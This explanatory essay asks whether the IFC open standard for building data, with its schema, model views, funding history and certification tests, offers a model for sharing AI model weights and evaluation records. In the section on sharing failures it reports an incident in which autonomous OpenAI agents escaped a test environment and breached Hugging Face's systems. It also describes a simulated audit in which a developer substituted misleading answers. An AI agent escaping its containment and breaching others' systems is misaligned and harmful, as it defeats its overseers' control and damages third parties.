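# Whether the IFC open standard in construction is a model for sharing AI model weights and evaluation records

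## Open formats, lock-in and the AI artefacts in question

Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) is an open standard for describing buildings and infrastructure as structured data. It is meant to let construction firms exchange digital building models without all buying the same software. An industry consortium has worked on it since 1994. The non-profit buildingSMART maintains it, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it as ISO 16739.

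AI developers have a superficially similar exchange problem. They hold trained models and the results of testing them. Other developers, outside evaluators, regulators and customers have reasons to want one or both, and the test results come in many incompatible formats. Whether AI developers could simply copy IFC depends on what IFC consists of and how much of the AI problem is about formats.

### An architect, an engineer and two programs

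Building information modelling (BIM) means designing and managing a building through a digital model of its objects and their properties. A drawing shows a wall as two parallel lines, while a BIM model stores it as an object with a thickness, a fire rating and a place on a particular floor. Software can count such objects, estimate their cost or check whether a duct runs through a wall.

Suppose an architect models an office block in one vendor's program and the structural engineer uses another's. Each program saves files in its own format. The engineer can rebuild the model by hand, find a translator, or buy the architect's software. Buying the software solves the problem for this job, but every later project adds more files in that vendor's format and more staff trained on its tools, which makes switching more expensive. Lock-in is a customer's dependence on one supplier because moving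 its data or work elsewhere costs too much.

Construction firms often face this problem because they form new teams for every project. *The IFC Standard* (Laakso and Kiviniemi, 2012) cites figures that put over 90% of the EU's construction workforce in companies with fewer than ten employees. A firm that small can hardly keep a licence for whatever software its next partner uses. Large clients have sometimes made the problem worse. *The Current Ability of the Architecture, Engineering, and Construction Industry to Exchange* (Palmer, 1986), an assessment for the US National Bureau of Standards, found 58 computer-aided design systems on sale to the industry. Large owners had at first responded by requiring every designer to use the owner's own system.

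### The arithmetic of a neutral format

Incompatible programs can be connected either by direct translators or through a neutral format. With direct translators, each of *n* programs needs a one-way translator into each of the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) in all. With a neutral format, each program needs one translator to write the format and one to read it, which makes 2*n* in all.

| Programs | Direct translators, *n*(*n* − 1) | With a neutral format, 2*n* |
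| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 58 | 3,306 | 116 |

With two programs, a neutral format requires more translators than direct translation, and with three it requires the same number. Beyond three, direct translation requires more, and the gap grows quickly. An eleventh program would add 20 direct translators to the existing 90, but only two with a neutral format. If one of ten vendors changes its internal format, somebody must repair 18 direct translators or two neutral ones. Palmer quotes the US Army Corps of Engineers, which tried direct translation and found that it was "impractical to maintain a direct translator as a custom implementation". Anyone writing a direct translator also has to understand both vendors' internal formats, which vendors usually keep private.

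The formula somewhat overstates the advantage of a neutral format. As Laakso and Kiviniemi point out, real projects don't need every program to exchange data with every other, since one large participant usually collects everybody's data. A count of translators also doesn't measure their quality. Any neutral format is a compromise between many systems, and any data it can't represent is lost in the exchange. Palmer found that programmers implemented the same specification differently, a problem that more translators would not fix.

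### What is in IFC

IFC covers three kinds of information about a building element. *An Overview of buildingSMART Standards*, an article in the construction-technology magazine AECbytes, uses a wall as an example. IFC can describe the wall's geometry, such as its height and thickness; its properties, such as how well it insulates and what its layers consist of; and its relationships, such as which floor it stands on and which rooms lie on either side.

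The standard centres on a schema, a formal definition of which kinds of data a record may hold and how they relate. buildingSMART arranges the schema in four layers. The lowest, the resource layer, defines general items such as units, shapes, dates and currencies, few of them specific to construction, as AEC Magazine's *IFC Schema* notes. These items cannot exist on their own and must be used by something in a higher layer. The core layer defines the most general concepts, and every entity in this layer and the two above it has a globally unique identifier. The interoperability layer holds entities that several disciplines share, and the domain layer holds those that belong to one. ODA's *IFC Schemas*, a guide for software developers, places beams, columns, walls and doors in the interoperability layer and a railway in the domain layer.

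Most IFC data travels as a plain text file in a format known as STEP. A simplified line for a wall might look like this:

`#210=IFCWALL('3vB2YO$MX4xv5uCqZZG05x',#5,'North wall',$,$,#190,#205,$,.SOLIDWALL.);`

The long string is the wall's identifier. Numbers with a hash sign point to other lines in the file, such as those for the wall's position and shape, and a dollar sign marks an empty slot. The values have no labels, so a program can identify the third one as the name only because the schema fixes the order. If a new version of the schema put an extra attribute at the front, software would misread every older file, so buildingSMART treats backward compatibility as a hard requirement "except in rare cases". It still deleted 25 entities, types and functions between the 2018 version and IFC 4.3. buildingSMART's *IFC (IFC4X3_ADD2) under development* also allows other encodings of the same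 content, including XML and JSON, two common formats for structured data.

IFC 4.3, dated 2024, is the current ISO standard, and IFC5 is under development. But the version software vendors implement most widely is still IFC2x3, which dates from the mid-2000s, according to Cassandro, Bruttini and colleagues (2026) in *Open Standards for Data Integration and Visualization Across the Project Lifecycle*.

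People also use IFC in a more limited way than the word "exchange" suggests, and AECbytes compares it to PDF. The engineer imports the architect's IFC file as a reference to design around. If a wall has to move, the architect moves it in the original program and exports a new IFC file.

### Narrowing the standard to one exchange

The full IFC schema is far larger than any single exchange needs. A program that calculates energy use can ignore much of what a structural engineer cares about. A model view definition (MVD) is a subset of IFC for one kind of exchange. According to buildingSMART's *MVD policy for IFC 4.x* (2021), it has three components: a selection of entities and properties, a set of agreements on how to connect them (such as how a material attaches to a wall), and a description of what the receiving software should do with the data. The software might only display the wall, or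 it might convert it into one of its own wall objects.

IFC 4.3 has three official model view definitions (MVDs). The Reference View serves mainly one-way exchange of the kind AECbytes describes. The Alignment-based View adds what roads and railways need. The Design Transfer View is for handing over a model that the receiver can keep editing. An engineer who wants to leave a vendor would most want this view, but buildingSMART conceded in 2021 that nobody had ever defined it properly.

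buildingSMART certifies software against Model View Definitions (MVDs), so saying that a program "supports IFC" means little without specifying which MVD it supports. Anyone can write an MVD, and people have written their own. If two MVDs rest on different agreements, a program that implements only one cannot read files that follow the other, even though both sets of files are IFC.

An MVD does not specify which facts a client wants on a given project. Clients have traditionally listed these in spreadsheets and PDFs, which software cannot check. The Information Delivery Specification (IDS) replaces them with a file that both people and software can read. Version 1.0 became a final standard in June 2024 (buildingSMART, 2024). More than 200 people from 34 countries worked on it, according to Construction Management's *Information Delivery Specification paves the way for openBIM*.

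Each requirement in an IDS file has a filter that selects objects and a list of what those objects must carry. In the worked example in *IDS* (van Berlo and Fischer, 2023), the client wants every wall to have the properties LoadBearing and FireRating. If LoadBearing is true, the fire rating must be one of ND, REI 30, REI 60, REI 90 or REI 120, where the numbers are minutes of resistance. Checking software compares the designer's IFC file with the client's IDS file and identifies the walls that fail.

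The scope of IDS is deliberately narrow. A client can use it to require that every window has a property for its type of glass, but needs a separate rule checker to require opaque glass in the toilets. When the software finds "REI 60" on a wall, it confirms that somebody entered a permitted value, but a different kind of test is needed to show whether the wall would survive an hour of fire.

### Weights and evaluation records

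The first of the two AI artefacts is a model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, make up a trained AI model. A weights file is mostly long arrays of these numbers, and existing formats such as safetensors already give each array a name, a shape and a numeric type. The comparison with a building model is loose, because anyone with the IFC schema can tell that an entry is a wall, while a single weight has no comparable meaning of its own. Nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading the file.

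People find that out mostly by testing, which produces the second artefact, the evaluation record. This is a structured account of one test, covering who ran it, on which AI model, with what settings and with what results. It usually comes from an evaluation harness, which is software that runs tests on a model and logs the results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common schema with fields for all of this, plus an optional file of instance-level data, meaning the prompt, output and score for each test item.

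A developer could build on another developer's model weights, and could use the evaluation records to compare models without paying to rerun the tests. A customer with the weights could run the model on its own machines or move it to another host, which is the closest AI equivalent to an engineer changing software. But a customer who rents a model over the internet never holds the weights, so it has no file to translate and would use evaluation records mostly to choose a supplier.

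Regulators have so far asked mainly for documents. For instance, California's SB 53 requires advanced AI developers to publish transparency reports (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

Outside evaluators sometimes want *white-box* access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses to mean access to a model's weights, architecture and activations (the intermediate values it computes while running). How much of this an evaluator needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting manipulated answers.

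### Four ways for sharing to fail

The simplest failure is a file that the receiver cannot read, as when the engineer cannot open the architect's native file. A common format directly solves this problem.

A file can also open without error and leave the receiver unsure what it means. People have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Batzner and colleagues recount that the difference came from the evaluation harness, which a reader could not have known from the two numbers alone. A format helps here too, if it has a defined field for each setting and people fill the fields in.

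A better file format does not help when the holder refuses or restricts access. In construction, Laakso and Kiviniemi mention firms that withhold data to protect business information or intellectual property, or for contractual reasons. AI developers resist giving auditors access on grounds of trade secrets and privacy, and still largely decide what access outsiders get. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public.

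Finally, a record may be readable and well defined but give the receiver no reason to believe it. In one of their simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues had a developer answer some queries with the model's response to a different input. A record of such an answer could satisfy any schema. A format can usefully include a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, but someone still has to fill it in honestly. Access to the model's internals exposed the substitution, so an evaluator who distrusts the records has good reason to ask for the model, and then faces the same problem of a developer who will not release it.

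A format addresses unreadable files and unclear meaning. If the IFC approach can also reduce withholding and distrust, it will do so through the institutions around the format.

### Three conditions to test

IFC has, or aims to have, three such institutions, and each is a condition to test against the evidence from construction and from AI.

One is a shared schema owner, a body that holds the standard, decides on changes and publishes each version. buildingSMART does this for IFC, with ISO as formal publisher. The incompatible MVDs give some idea of what happens when everyone can extend a standard separately. For AI, the question is who could hold a schema that competing developers would all accept.

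The second is certification, in which somebody other than the vendor tests whether a program follows the standard. In 1986, eight years before work on IFC began, Palmer was calling for a public programme to validate translators. Such a test establishes only that a program conforms to the written standard, and two conforming programs may still fail to exchange a building model correctly. With evaluation records it is also unclear what one would certify, since checking the harness that writes a record is different from checking that the result in it is true.

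The third is mandatory delivery, where a client or authority requires data to be handed over in a named format. A building owner can require IFC in the contract, and an architect who wants the commission has to comply. Of the three, mandatory delivery is the most directly relevant to withholding. In AI, the requirement would have to come from a regulator or from a customer large enough to insist.

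## Who has owned and paid for the IFC schema since 1994

A software vendor convened the group that started IFC, and the group at first meant to keep the schema for its members, so IFC did not begin with a neutral owner. Volunteers and research projects did most of the early work. The fullest history is by Laakso and Kiviniemi, who drew on published papers and minutes from the Nordic members' meetings. Many of their cost figures come from Kiviniemi's earlier work.

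### Leaving STEP

In 1984 an ISO subcommittee decided that no existing format could grow into a common standard for product data across manufacturing industries, so it began work on STEP, the Standard for the Exchange of Product Model Data. Most IFC data still uses STEP's file format. Construction was one of several industries STEP was planned to cover. Its first release came out in December 1994, and work on its core model for buildings continued until 1997.

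In August 1994 twelve US organisations met to see whether they could move faster. Laakso and Kiviniemi list them as AT&T, Archibus, Autodesk, Carrier, HOK, Honeywell, Jaros Baum & Bolles, LBNL (a national laboratory), Primavera, Softdesk, Timberline and Tishman. Autodesk, which makes the drafting program AutoCAD, had brought them together. In *Smarter infrastructure with open data standards* (2021), Autodesk recalls inviting "12 other software vendors", which doesn't match the list. Only five of the twelve, including Autodesk, were mainly software companies. Most of the others designed, built or equipped buildings, so they were closer to customers for the software.

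The group borrowed heavily from STEP, the project it was leaving. Charles Eastman, who wrote an influential textbook on building models, estimated that about half the objects and types in the first IFC releases came from STEP. By 1997 the twelve had founded an alliance, the IAI, which signed a cooperation agreement with STEP that year. The main difference between the two bodies was pace. Two researchers wrote that year that "STEP must take as much time as necessary; the IAI must act quickly".

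### Why a market leader might want a neutral format

Laakso and Kiviniemi assume that a software company with a dominant market share has no business reason to lower barriers to competition. If they are right, Autodesk's role is odd. Autodesk says only that it wanted to help people share information across platforms, but there are also commercial explanations.

A design program is worth more if other programs can use its output. Timberline's estimating software and Primavera's scheduling software would both benefit from reading an architect's model, and neither was a substitute for AutoCAD. The original plan was for a set of C++ classes, ready-made code that developers could use to build applications that worked together. That would have suited a vendor that wanted others to build around its product. Autodesk's users then insisted that the result not be proprietary.

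Openness also helps to sell software. When heavy industry pushed for IGES, a neutral drawing format published in 1980, vendors at first feared having to disclose a competitive advantage. They soon found that supporting it was good marketing and improved their chances of winning government contracts. Autodesk now uses IFC similarly. Its 2021 article presents certification as a sign that customers can use a product "without worrying about being locked in to one vendor", and customers with that assurance have less reason to hesitate before buying.

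The market leader also may not lose many customers if a neutral format exists. Laakso and Kiviniemi cite research by Chen and Forman, which found that vendors in a market with open standards could still keep switching costs high by adding proprietary extensions and bundling products. A dominant vendor can therefore sponsor an open standard without acting against its own interests, though none of this establishes what Autodesk intended in 1994.

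### From members only to free publication

In September 1995 the twelve companies formally founded the Industry Alliance for Interoperability and let other companies join. A year later it became the International Alliance for Interoperability and had seven regional chapters, each a separate organisation. By 1999 it had more than 600 member companies in over 20 countries.

At this stage "open" meant that any company in the industry could join. Nordic minutes from 1996 record the intention to give only members access to the schema. Access was the obvious thing to offer in return for a fee, but members needed to exchange files with whatever software their partners used, including software from companies that had not joined.

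By 1999 new members were joining the alliance more slowly than expected, some old ones were losing patience, and the industry had shown little enthusiasm for the first releases. At a summit in Munich that October, the members formally discussed publishing the schema to everyone. They approved this in Melbourne in February 2000, and from then on anyone could read and implement IFC for free. They also began working to have ISO publish it.

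The alliance's difficulties continued after the Melbourne meeting, which according to the Nordic minutes gave "new hope for the future of IAI". Around the same time, some vendors were planning to charge would-be adopters $2,000 for the test files they needed for certification. In October 2000 the Nordic board complained that international resources were lacking and that absent chapters made it very hard to get a majority for anything.

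ISO published the stable core of IFC in 2005 as a Publicly Available Specification, a route for documents written by outside bodies. The alliance renamed itself buildingSMART in 2006. IFC became a full ISO standard with IFC4, first released in 2013, and Cassandro and colleagues date the later ISO editions to 2018 and 2024. The founders had left an ISO project because it was slow, but the alliance later returned to ISO for legitimacy. This has slowed changes to the schema. Cassandro and colleagues note that new definitions have to go through lengthy reviews, and that researchers and firms often write their own extensions instead.

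### Cash and contributed labour

Laakso and Kiviniemi report what the alliance spent on each early release and the estimated value of the work others contributed to it.

| Release | Published | Alliance's cash cost | Contributed work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFC 1.0 | January 1997 | $60,000 | $1.6 million |
| IFC 1.5 | November 1997 | $225,000 | $250,000 |
| IFC 2.0 | April 1999 | under $400,000 | $2.5 million |
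| IFC 2x | October 2000 | $500,000 | $5 million |

Across the four releases, contributors put in about $9.4 million of work, compared with at most $1.2 million in cash. The ratio is rough because the value of donated hours depends on the assumed hourly rate. By another estimate in the same history, the alliance paid for about 30% of the technical work and got the rest free.

The budget figures are also not entirely consistent. Laakso and Kiviniemi put the alliance's annual budget at $100,000 to $150,000, although an estimate for 1997 was about $200,000. Cash spending on the four releases averaged up to $240,000 a year over five years. Either the lower figure comes from years with smaller budgets or some of the cash came from outside the central budget. On any of these figures, the central organisation was tiny, with one administrator and a few technical people working part-time. Companies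 and national research programmes paid for many other contributors' time and travel.

According to Kiviniemi, the focus of development was "determined by whoever can provide the core group with funding". For example, a research programme might fund a project on heating systems, whose staff would write the definitions IFC lacked and offer them to the alliance for free. The alliance might think it more urgent to fix the existing definitions of walls, but have nobody to do it. Different projects sometimes defined overlapping things. Laakso and Kiviniemi speculate that the alliance was unlikely to turn down a contribution even when it did not fit the priorities.

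The alliance paid nobody to help vendors implement the schema or to monitor how well they did it. It promoted each release for its new features, although commercial software supported only a small fraction of those in earlier releases.

Project funding sometimes paid for consolidation. Between 2002 and 2005, a Finnish project called ProIT, run jointly by public bodies and construction companies, wrote modelling guidelines for the country's industry. To make the guidelines usable, its staff also defined subsets of IFC for particular exchanges, which later contributed to MVDs. These funders wanted to use the standard on actual buildings, so they had a reason to make it smaller.

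Laakso and Kiviniemi suggest three reasons why IFC had more trouble raising money than industry consortia usually do: it was a free common good, it dealt in universal concepts that vendors could not readily implement, and some vendors had little business reason to give up their own formats. The decision in Melbourne probably made the first problem worse, since companies no longer had to join to use the schema.

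### The useful minimum

The first release of IFC supported only ten processes, such as designing heating systems or managing a facility. Later releases quickly widened its scope. IFC 2x2, released in 2003, added structural analysis, two-dimensional drawing and support for checking building codes, among other things. The next release, in 2006, mainly gave software developers a chance to catch up.

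William Behrman had criticised this approach in 2002, after comparing IFC with other computing standards, including those of the internet. He argued that successful standards start small, are tested in working software and grow as people use them, whereas IFC had tried to define a whole industry from the top down. He also blamed too little involvement by software vendors. Laakso and Kiviniemi reject that last point, since vendors had founded and funded the effort. They think the problem was that the alliance usually published a release before finding out whether anyone could implement it. They also say the founders had wanted a minimal standard but failed to find one that worked. Two programs can't exchange even one wall until their developers agree on what a wall is and how it relates to a floor.

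In 2006 Jiri Hietanen and Sakari Lehtinen proposed a compromise in a four-page paper called *The useful minimum*. They defined the useful minimum as the smallest scope at which IFC works better for exchanging data than any other available format. An exchange that meets this test gives people a reason to use IFC now and gives vendors a reason to support that exchange well. buildingSMART could then add other exchanges. MVDs became an official part of IFC that year, after a proposal by a group that software vendors had joined to coordinate their work.

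Subsets of the schema, called Model View Definitions (MVDs), limited what a program had to support. But in a 2009 buildingSMART survey with just over 200 responses, 30% disagreed that MVDs were easy to understand. The schema itself also kept growing. It has since expanded to cover roads and railways, and the 2024 ISO document is almost 500 pages long.

### Forty ways to assign a material

*Proposal for a Modern Foundation for a Data-Driven Built Environment* (van Berlo, Krijnen and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFC now has forty ways to assign a material to an object and more than 170 kinds of geometric building block. Getting from a material to its colour takes ten steps through intermediate entries. Van Berlo and colleagues want to replace the current design, so they have a reason to dwell on its faults, but anyone with the schema can check these counts.

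IFC's many options make it much harder to write a program that reads the format than one that writes it. An architect's design program can always record that a wall is concrete in the same way, but a viewer or cost-estimating program has to open files from many design programs, each of which may record it differently. Its developers must either handle every method or accept that some walls will be imported with no material. Geometry poses the same problem, and in practice different programs support different subsets of the options.

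This weakens the argument that a neutral format is better simply because it needs fewer translators. Software that reads forty versions of the same fact takes much more work to build than software that writes one. Developers of viewers, checkers and other tools that use the output therefore have a harder job than the companies that make the main design programs.

buildingSMART's commitment to backward compatibility rules out simply deleting thirty-nine of the options. As a result, van Berlo and colleagues say, the scope of the standard rarely shrinks.

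### What IFC5 would change

Van Berlo and colleagues propose a new architecture, which came out of buildingSMART's IFC 5 project. It keeps much of the existing vocabulary but changes how people store and exchange the data.

In the current format, a file holds one complete model. The proposed format would give a wall an identifier and store each piece of information about it as a small entry containing that identifier, a property and its value. The entries can be in different files, called layers. An architect might keep the wall's shape in one layer, with its materials in a second and the fire engineer's requirements in a third. Software loads the layers and combines all the entries that have the wall's identifier. An architect could also share the walls with an engineer without the finishes.

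Updates become much smaller as a result. Changing one property now means sending the whole model again. Van Berlo and colleagues tested this on a simple building, changing property values twice. With the current format, they had to send a 7.91 MB file three times. The new format needed a larger first file of 10.10 MB, but each update was 0.0004 MB. Removing the spaces and line breaks cut that first file to 3.39 MB. The test used a single small model, so the exact ratios may differ for a hospital or an airport.

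Layers also let users trace who wrote what. An IFC file today records one author and one authoring program, and each object's history covers only its latest version. In the proposal, if the architect's layer gives a wall a fire rating of R30 and the engineer's gives it R60, the software keeps both ratings and warns the user, but a person still has to decide which is right.

The proposal would also split the standard into modules. A small core would cover how to identify, group and position objects, and specialists in railways or tunnels could revise their own parts without waiting for everyone else. The sending program would always have to supply an explicit shape, such as a mesh of triangles, even if it also sent the instructions for constructing it. Design programs already compute such meshes to draw the model on screen, so this would move work from the receiver to the sender with little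 extra computation.

IFC5 is not yet a standard. *Future of the Industry Foundation Classes* (Berlo et al., 2021) described a taskforce that met every two weeks, following a technical roadmap from April 2020. buildingSMART has released an alpha version, according to its *Master IFC 5*, and the personal site lvanlier dates it to May and June 2025. The 2026 proposal marks the end of an incubation phase, but the buildingSMART and ISO approval processes are still to come. Cassandro and colleagues compared the plans with earlier versions and concluded that IFC5 redistributes complexity without removing it. Someone will have to manage the versions of its modules and keep identifiers consistent across files.

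### Objections from open-source developers

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who use or write free software. In the July and August 2025 forum thread *Is IFC5 Autodesk's Trojan horse?*, several of them discussed what the change would mean for Bonsai, a free program that edits IFC data directly instead of exporting a copy.

A commenter called brunopostle argued that IFC5 treats everybody else's work as read-only. An engineer can place changes on top of the architect's model but does not take over the model. Most firms already use IFC this way, and brunopostle thought that IFC5 should make it more practical. But vendors would also like firms to use it this way, since the editable original stays in the vendor's program. Better layering of reference copies does not much help a customer who wants to leave a vendor.

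Brunopostle also objected to losing the numbered lines in current IFC files, which let two people edit separate copies and merge the results, as programmers do with code. Building elements would keep their global identifiers, but he expected smaller entries to become impossible to track. Another commenter, JanF, saw no problem in an example file, since its entries refer to one another by identifier. Brunopostle said that the line numbers matter only to programs like Bonsai. Losing them is therefore a real drawback for a few developers, but most users probably wouldn't notice.

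Other people in the thread worried that each vendor would name things its own way. JanF found that the example still used IFC's classes and standard properties. But the proposal by van Berlo and colleagues lets a file define its own properties locally, and Cassandro and colleagues warn that too much project-specific data could undermine interoperability. The danger is real and depends on how firmly buildingSMART enforces the shared definitions.

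Less evidence supports the suspicion in the thread's title. The 2026 proposal has nine authors, and none lists Autodesk as an employer. Two work for buildingSMART, and another works for HOK, the architecture firm that was among the twelve founders in 1994. One later commenter was enthusiastic about the modules, provided that architects and engineers help write them so that vendors don't choose the content for profit.

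### buildingSMART today

buildingSMART had 13 chapters in 2011. It has since confirmed its 40th, according to buildingSMART's *Read the December Newsletter* (2025). The chapters are still separate associations with their own members and income, which makes it harder to follow the money.

For example, the German chapter, buildingSMART Deutschland, reported revenue of €3.09 million for 2025 in its annual report, *Jahres- und Rechenschaftsbericht 2025* (2026). Members' fees brought in €1.29 million, and a programme that certifies people's BIM skills another €640,000. The chapter had 798 ordinary members, including 311 in planning and design, 128 in software, 68 building owners or operators, and 62 contractors. Software companies are therefore a minority, at least by number. Membership has nearly stopped growing. The chapter gained a net four members during the year, and 57 left at the end of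 it.

Little of the fee income can be traced to the international body. The German chapter spent about €37,000, or about 3% of its fee income, on subscriptions to buildingSMART International and several other organisations. It also buys certification and technical services from the international body, but its accounts combine these with other purchases. Vendors and universities continue to contribute work. Autodesk said in 2021 that it had an internal group working on IFC for infrastructure, and that the Technical University of Munich was leading much of the development of IFC 4.3.

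The international organisation's chief executive, Clive Billiald, resigned in late 2024, and buildingSMART Deutschland describes a governance crisis since then. Alfred Waschl, elected chairman in 2025, fell ill within months and stepped down at the end of the year. The German chapter called the board unable to act and unwilling to reform, and blamed conflicting interests among its members. The chapters disagreed about what needed fixing, from job descriptions to financial controls. This is one side's account, and the German chapter's deputy chairman was also the international board's vice chair. In its outlook for 2026, the chapter did not expect the board to function again until an election in June.

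The chapters seem to agree on finishing IFC 4.3, and perhaps a version 4.4 that includes tunnels, before ISO starts on the new generation. ISO has also adopted a policy on how compatible new editions must be with old ones, which buildingSMART's *Read the November Newsletter* (2025) presents as a step towards stable development.

### What a schema owner needs

An organization can be a neutral owner of a schema even if a company with a stake in the schema founded it. It matters more whether the founder can later take the schema back or charge rivals for it, and since 2000 nobody has needed the alliance's permission to implement IFC. This also protects users when the owner is in trouble, because a deadlocked board can delay the next version but does not stop anyone from using the current one. A leading AI developer could reasonably start a schema for evaluation records on the same terms, but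 it would have to give up control early to a body in which both the companies that write the records and the people who read them have votes.

The owner also needs some money that isn't tied to a specific project. Contributors tend to pay for the additions they want, and few will volunteer to remove duplicate definitions or answer implementers' questions. The sums are small by the AI industry's standards. The first four IFC releases cost about $1.2 million in cash, which would pay for only a handful of engineers for a year. Raising that much should be fairly easy, but finding funders who will let someone else decide how to spend it should be harder.

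Keeping the first scope narrow requires refusing contributions, and steady funding would make that easier. By Hietanen and Lehtinen's criterion, a schema for evaluation records should start with one exchange that people currently do badly, such as comparing two laboratories' scores on the same test. It should do that better than a spreadsheet or a PDF before anyone adds fields for other kinds of evaluation.

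Revision is the hardest part of IFC to copy. In the late 1990s the alliance aimed for a major release every year, and later for one about every three years. The full ISO editions have come five or six years apart, and software vendors still implement a 2006 version more widely than any other. The construction industry can tolerate this pace because building parts such as walls change slowly. AI developers change their models and tests within months. The owner of an evaluation schema would therefore need a small core that rarely changes and separate parts that it can revise quickly. It would also need the authority to retire old fields before duplicate ways of recording the same score accumulate.

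## What tests of IFC software and its certification found

Each vendor writes its own code to convert its internal model into IFC and back, so two programs that use the same published schema may still exchange a building incorrectly. Researchers have tested this code repeatedly since about 2001 and found that programs, including ones with official IFC certificates, often lost or changed parts of a building.

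### One wall, exported twice

A tester can check a program's export by drawing a wall, exporting it and confirming that the file describes a wall in a way that IFC allows. The tester can check its import by opening a valid file and confirming that a wall appears. A program can pass both checks and still lose data, because IFC allows several descriptions of the same wall and the program's internal model may be unable to represent the one the sender used.

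Pazlar and Turk (2008), in *Interoperability in Practice*, tested IFC exchange between three popular architectural programs: Autodesk's Architectural Desktop 2005, Graphisoft's ArchiCAD 9 and Nemetschek's Allplan 2005. They drew a plain concrete wall in each program and exported it to IFC. They then opened every file in all three programs and exported it again without editing anything.

Architectural Desktop could not reproduce even its own wall. Its first export described the wall as an extruded solid, a flat outline stretched to a given height, while its second described six separate faces. IFC allows both descriptions, and the wall looked the same on screen, but the second version's geometry took 33 entries in the file instead of 13. An engineer can make the extruded wall taller by changing one number, but with six separate faces has to work out which ones to move.

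| Wall drawn in | Change in file size after Architectural Desktop | After ArchiCAD | After Allplan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architectural Desktop | +35.3% | +34.3% | −14.9% |
| ArchiCAD | +26.3% | 0% | −36.5% |
| Allplan | +60.4% | +72.1% | 0% |

ArchiCAD and Allplan returned their own walls intact, apart from the file header and some identifiers, but both altered walls from other programs. File size is only a rough indicator of damage, because a longer file may contain the same information.

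Other changes were plainly errors. When Pazlar and Turk added a door to the ArchiCAD wall, the original file placed the door panel in the middle, but Allplan's copy had it on the left and Architectural Desktop's had it on the right. ArchiCAD could export extra properties that IFC had no standard fields for. Architectural Desktop kept these, but Allplan dropped them all.

Tests with models of whole buildings gave mixed results. One model kept all its main objects in all three programs. Another lost all 49 windows in Allplan, leaving holes in the walls. ArchiCAD turned the same building's 75 beams into 166, and it lost a floor slab and two staircases from an office model that it had produced.

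A group at the University of Auckland was doing similar work at the same time, and argued that vendors should add round-trip tests once their software passed conformance tests. In a round-trip test, the tester imports an IFC file into a program, exports it again without editing anything and compares the two files. Conformance tests examine the import or the export alone, whereas a round trip checks whether the two are consistent with each other. Round trips also require fewer tests. Testing each of ten programs against itself takes ten round trips, while testing every one-way exchange among them takes 90 tests. According to Pazlar and Turk, the Auckland group found that most changes were small and harmless, although some physical objects disappeared. Some changes are desirable, such as a note of which program last handled the file.

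A round trip can miss errors, however. Suppose a program writes "left" for every door panel in the middle, and reads "left" as "middle". It will reproduce those panels correctly when it reopens its own file, but other programs will put them on the left. So round trips are a useful addition to tests between different programs, but can't replace them.

### The first certificates

buildingSMART's *IFC Certification 2.0 procedure* dates the first official certification specification to 2002, but certification itself began earlier. Laakso and Kiviniemi describe an urgent push to get certified products onto the market around the first IFC releases. The alliance had little money for testing, so it settled for simple tests. Only members could read the official guide to them.

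Pazlar and Turk describe a certification process with two stages. Vendors first tested their software at public workshops on simple models of elements such as spaces, walls, beams and columns. After customers had used the software for at least six months and approved its quality, vendors returned for a second test with data from real projects.

Accounts differ on whether certification covered imports. Laakso and Kiviniemi say the tests checked only exports, while Pazlar and Turk describe vendors importing one another's files at the workshops. Perhaps the workshops included imports but nobody assessed them systematically. Either way, a buyer could infer little from the certificate about how well a program would open files from other programs.

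Laakso and Kiviniemi report that certified products were not good enough for reliable exchange on real projects. This is unsurprising, because a test on a single straight wall cannot show whether software keeps walls joined at corners or windows attached to their openings. When Pazlar and Turk moved on to whole buildings, they found misaligned columns, loose openings and broken connections between walls.

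The alliance's guidance, which Pazlar and Turk quote, warned users that it was "the responsibility of the implementer to ensure the quality of the IFC interface". A customer who saw only the certification logo would probably have expected more assurance of quality.

### Certification for a named exchange

In 2010 buildingSMART adopted a new certification scheme. A vendor could now get a two-year certificate for a particular model view definition (MVD), which covers one kind of exchange. Import and export had separate tests, and a central web platform replaced much of the travel and many of the spreadsheets previously involved.

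To test export, the vendor follows instructions to build a set of test models, and the platform checks the exported files against the MVD's rules. Import is harder to automate because the platform can't inspect the result inside the vendor's program, so buildingSMART supplies calibration files and people check how the program imports them. On its *Service to developers* page, buildingSMART also promised vendors test cases of varying size and complexity, and access to a team of IFC experts.

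Certificates came slowly. Cleveland's *First Four Successes For buildingSMART's Certification 2.0* reports that the first four products received theirs in March 2013. They were Revit Architecture, ArchiCAD, Allplan and Scia Engineer, and all four certificates were for export only.

*Interoperability Analysis of IFC-Based Data Exchange Between Heterogeneous BIM Software* (Lai and Deng, 2018) reports that by 2018, 30 programs had a certificate for import and 23 for export, but only 14 had both. All of these certificates were for IFC2x3. If both totals include those 14, 39 programs had at least one certificate. An incomplete buildingSMART survey from 2013 had listed over 200 programs that could import or export IFC.

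Lai and Deng also tested three programs with a five-storey office building. They modelled its architecture in ArchiCAD, its structure in Tekla Structures and its pipes and other services in MagiCAD, each certified for the discipline it was used for. They then imported each model into the other programs and, where possible, exported it again.

ArchiCAD reproduced its own architectural model almost exactly, but it made the structural model's file about 195 times as large. Tekla had described each reinforcing bar as a disc swept along a line, a compact description that ArchiCAD didn't support, so ArchiCAD replaced the bars with nearly 2.4 million flat faces. MagiCAD, which exports through Revit, returned the structural model with no objects labelled as beams or reinforcing bars, and with 333 new generic objects instead.

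Lai and Deng conclude that programs handle their own discipline well but have trouble with others. This is a serious weakness because IFC is meant to connect disciplines, and a certificate for one discipline doesn't reveal it. Some caution is needed because Lai and Deng were also testing their own IFC platform, which they recommend as part of the solution. But the file sizes and missing labels don't depend on the platform's quality.

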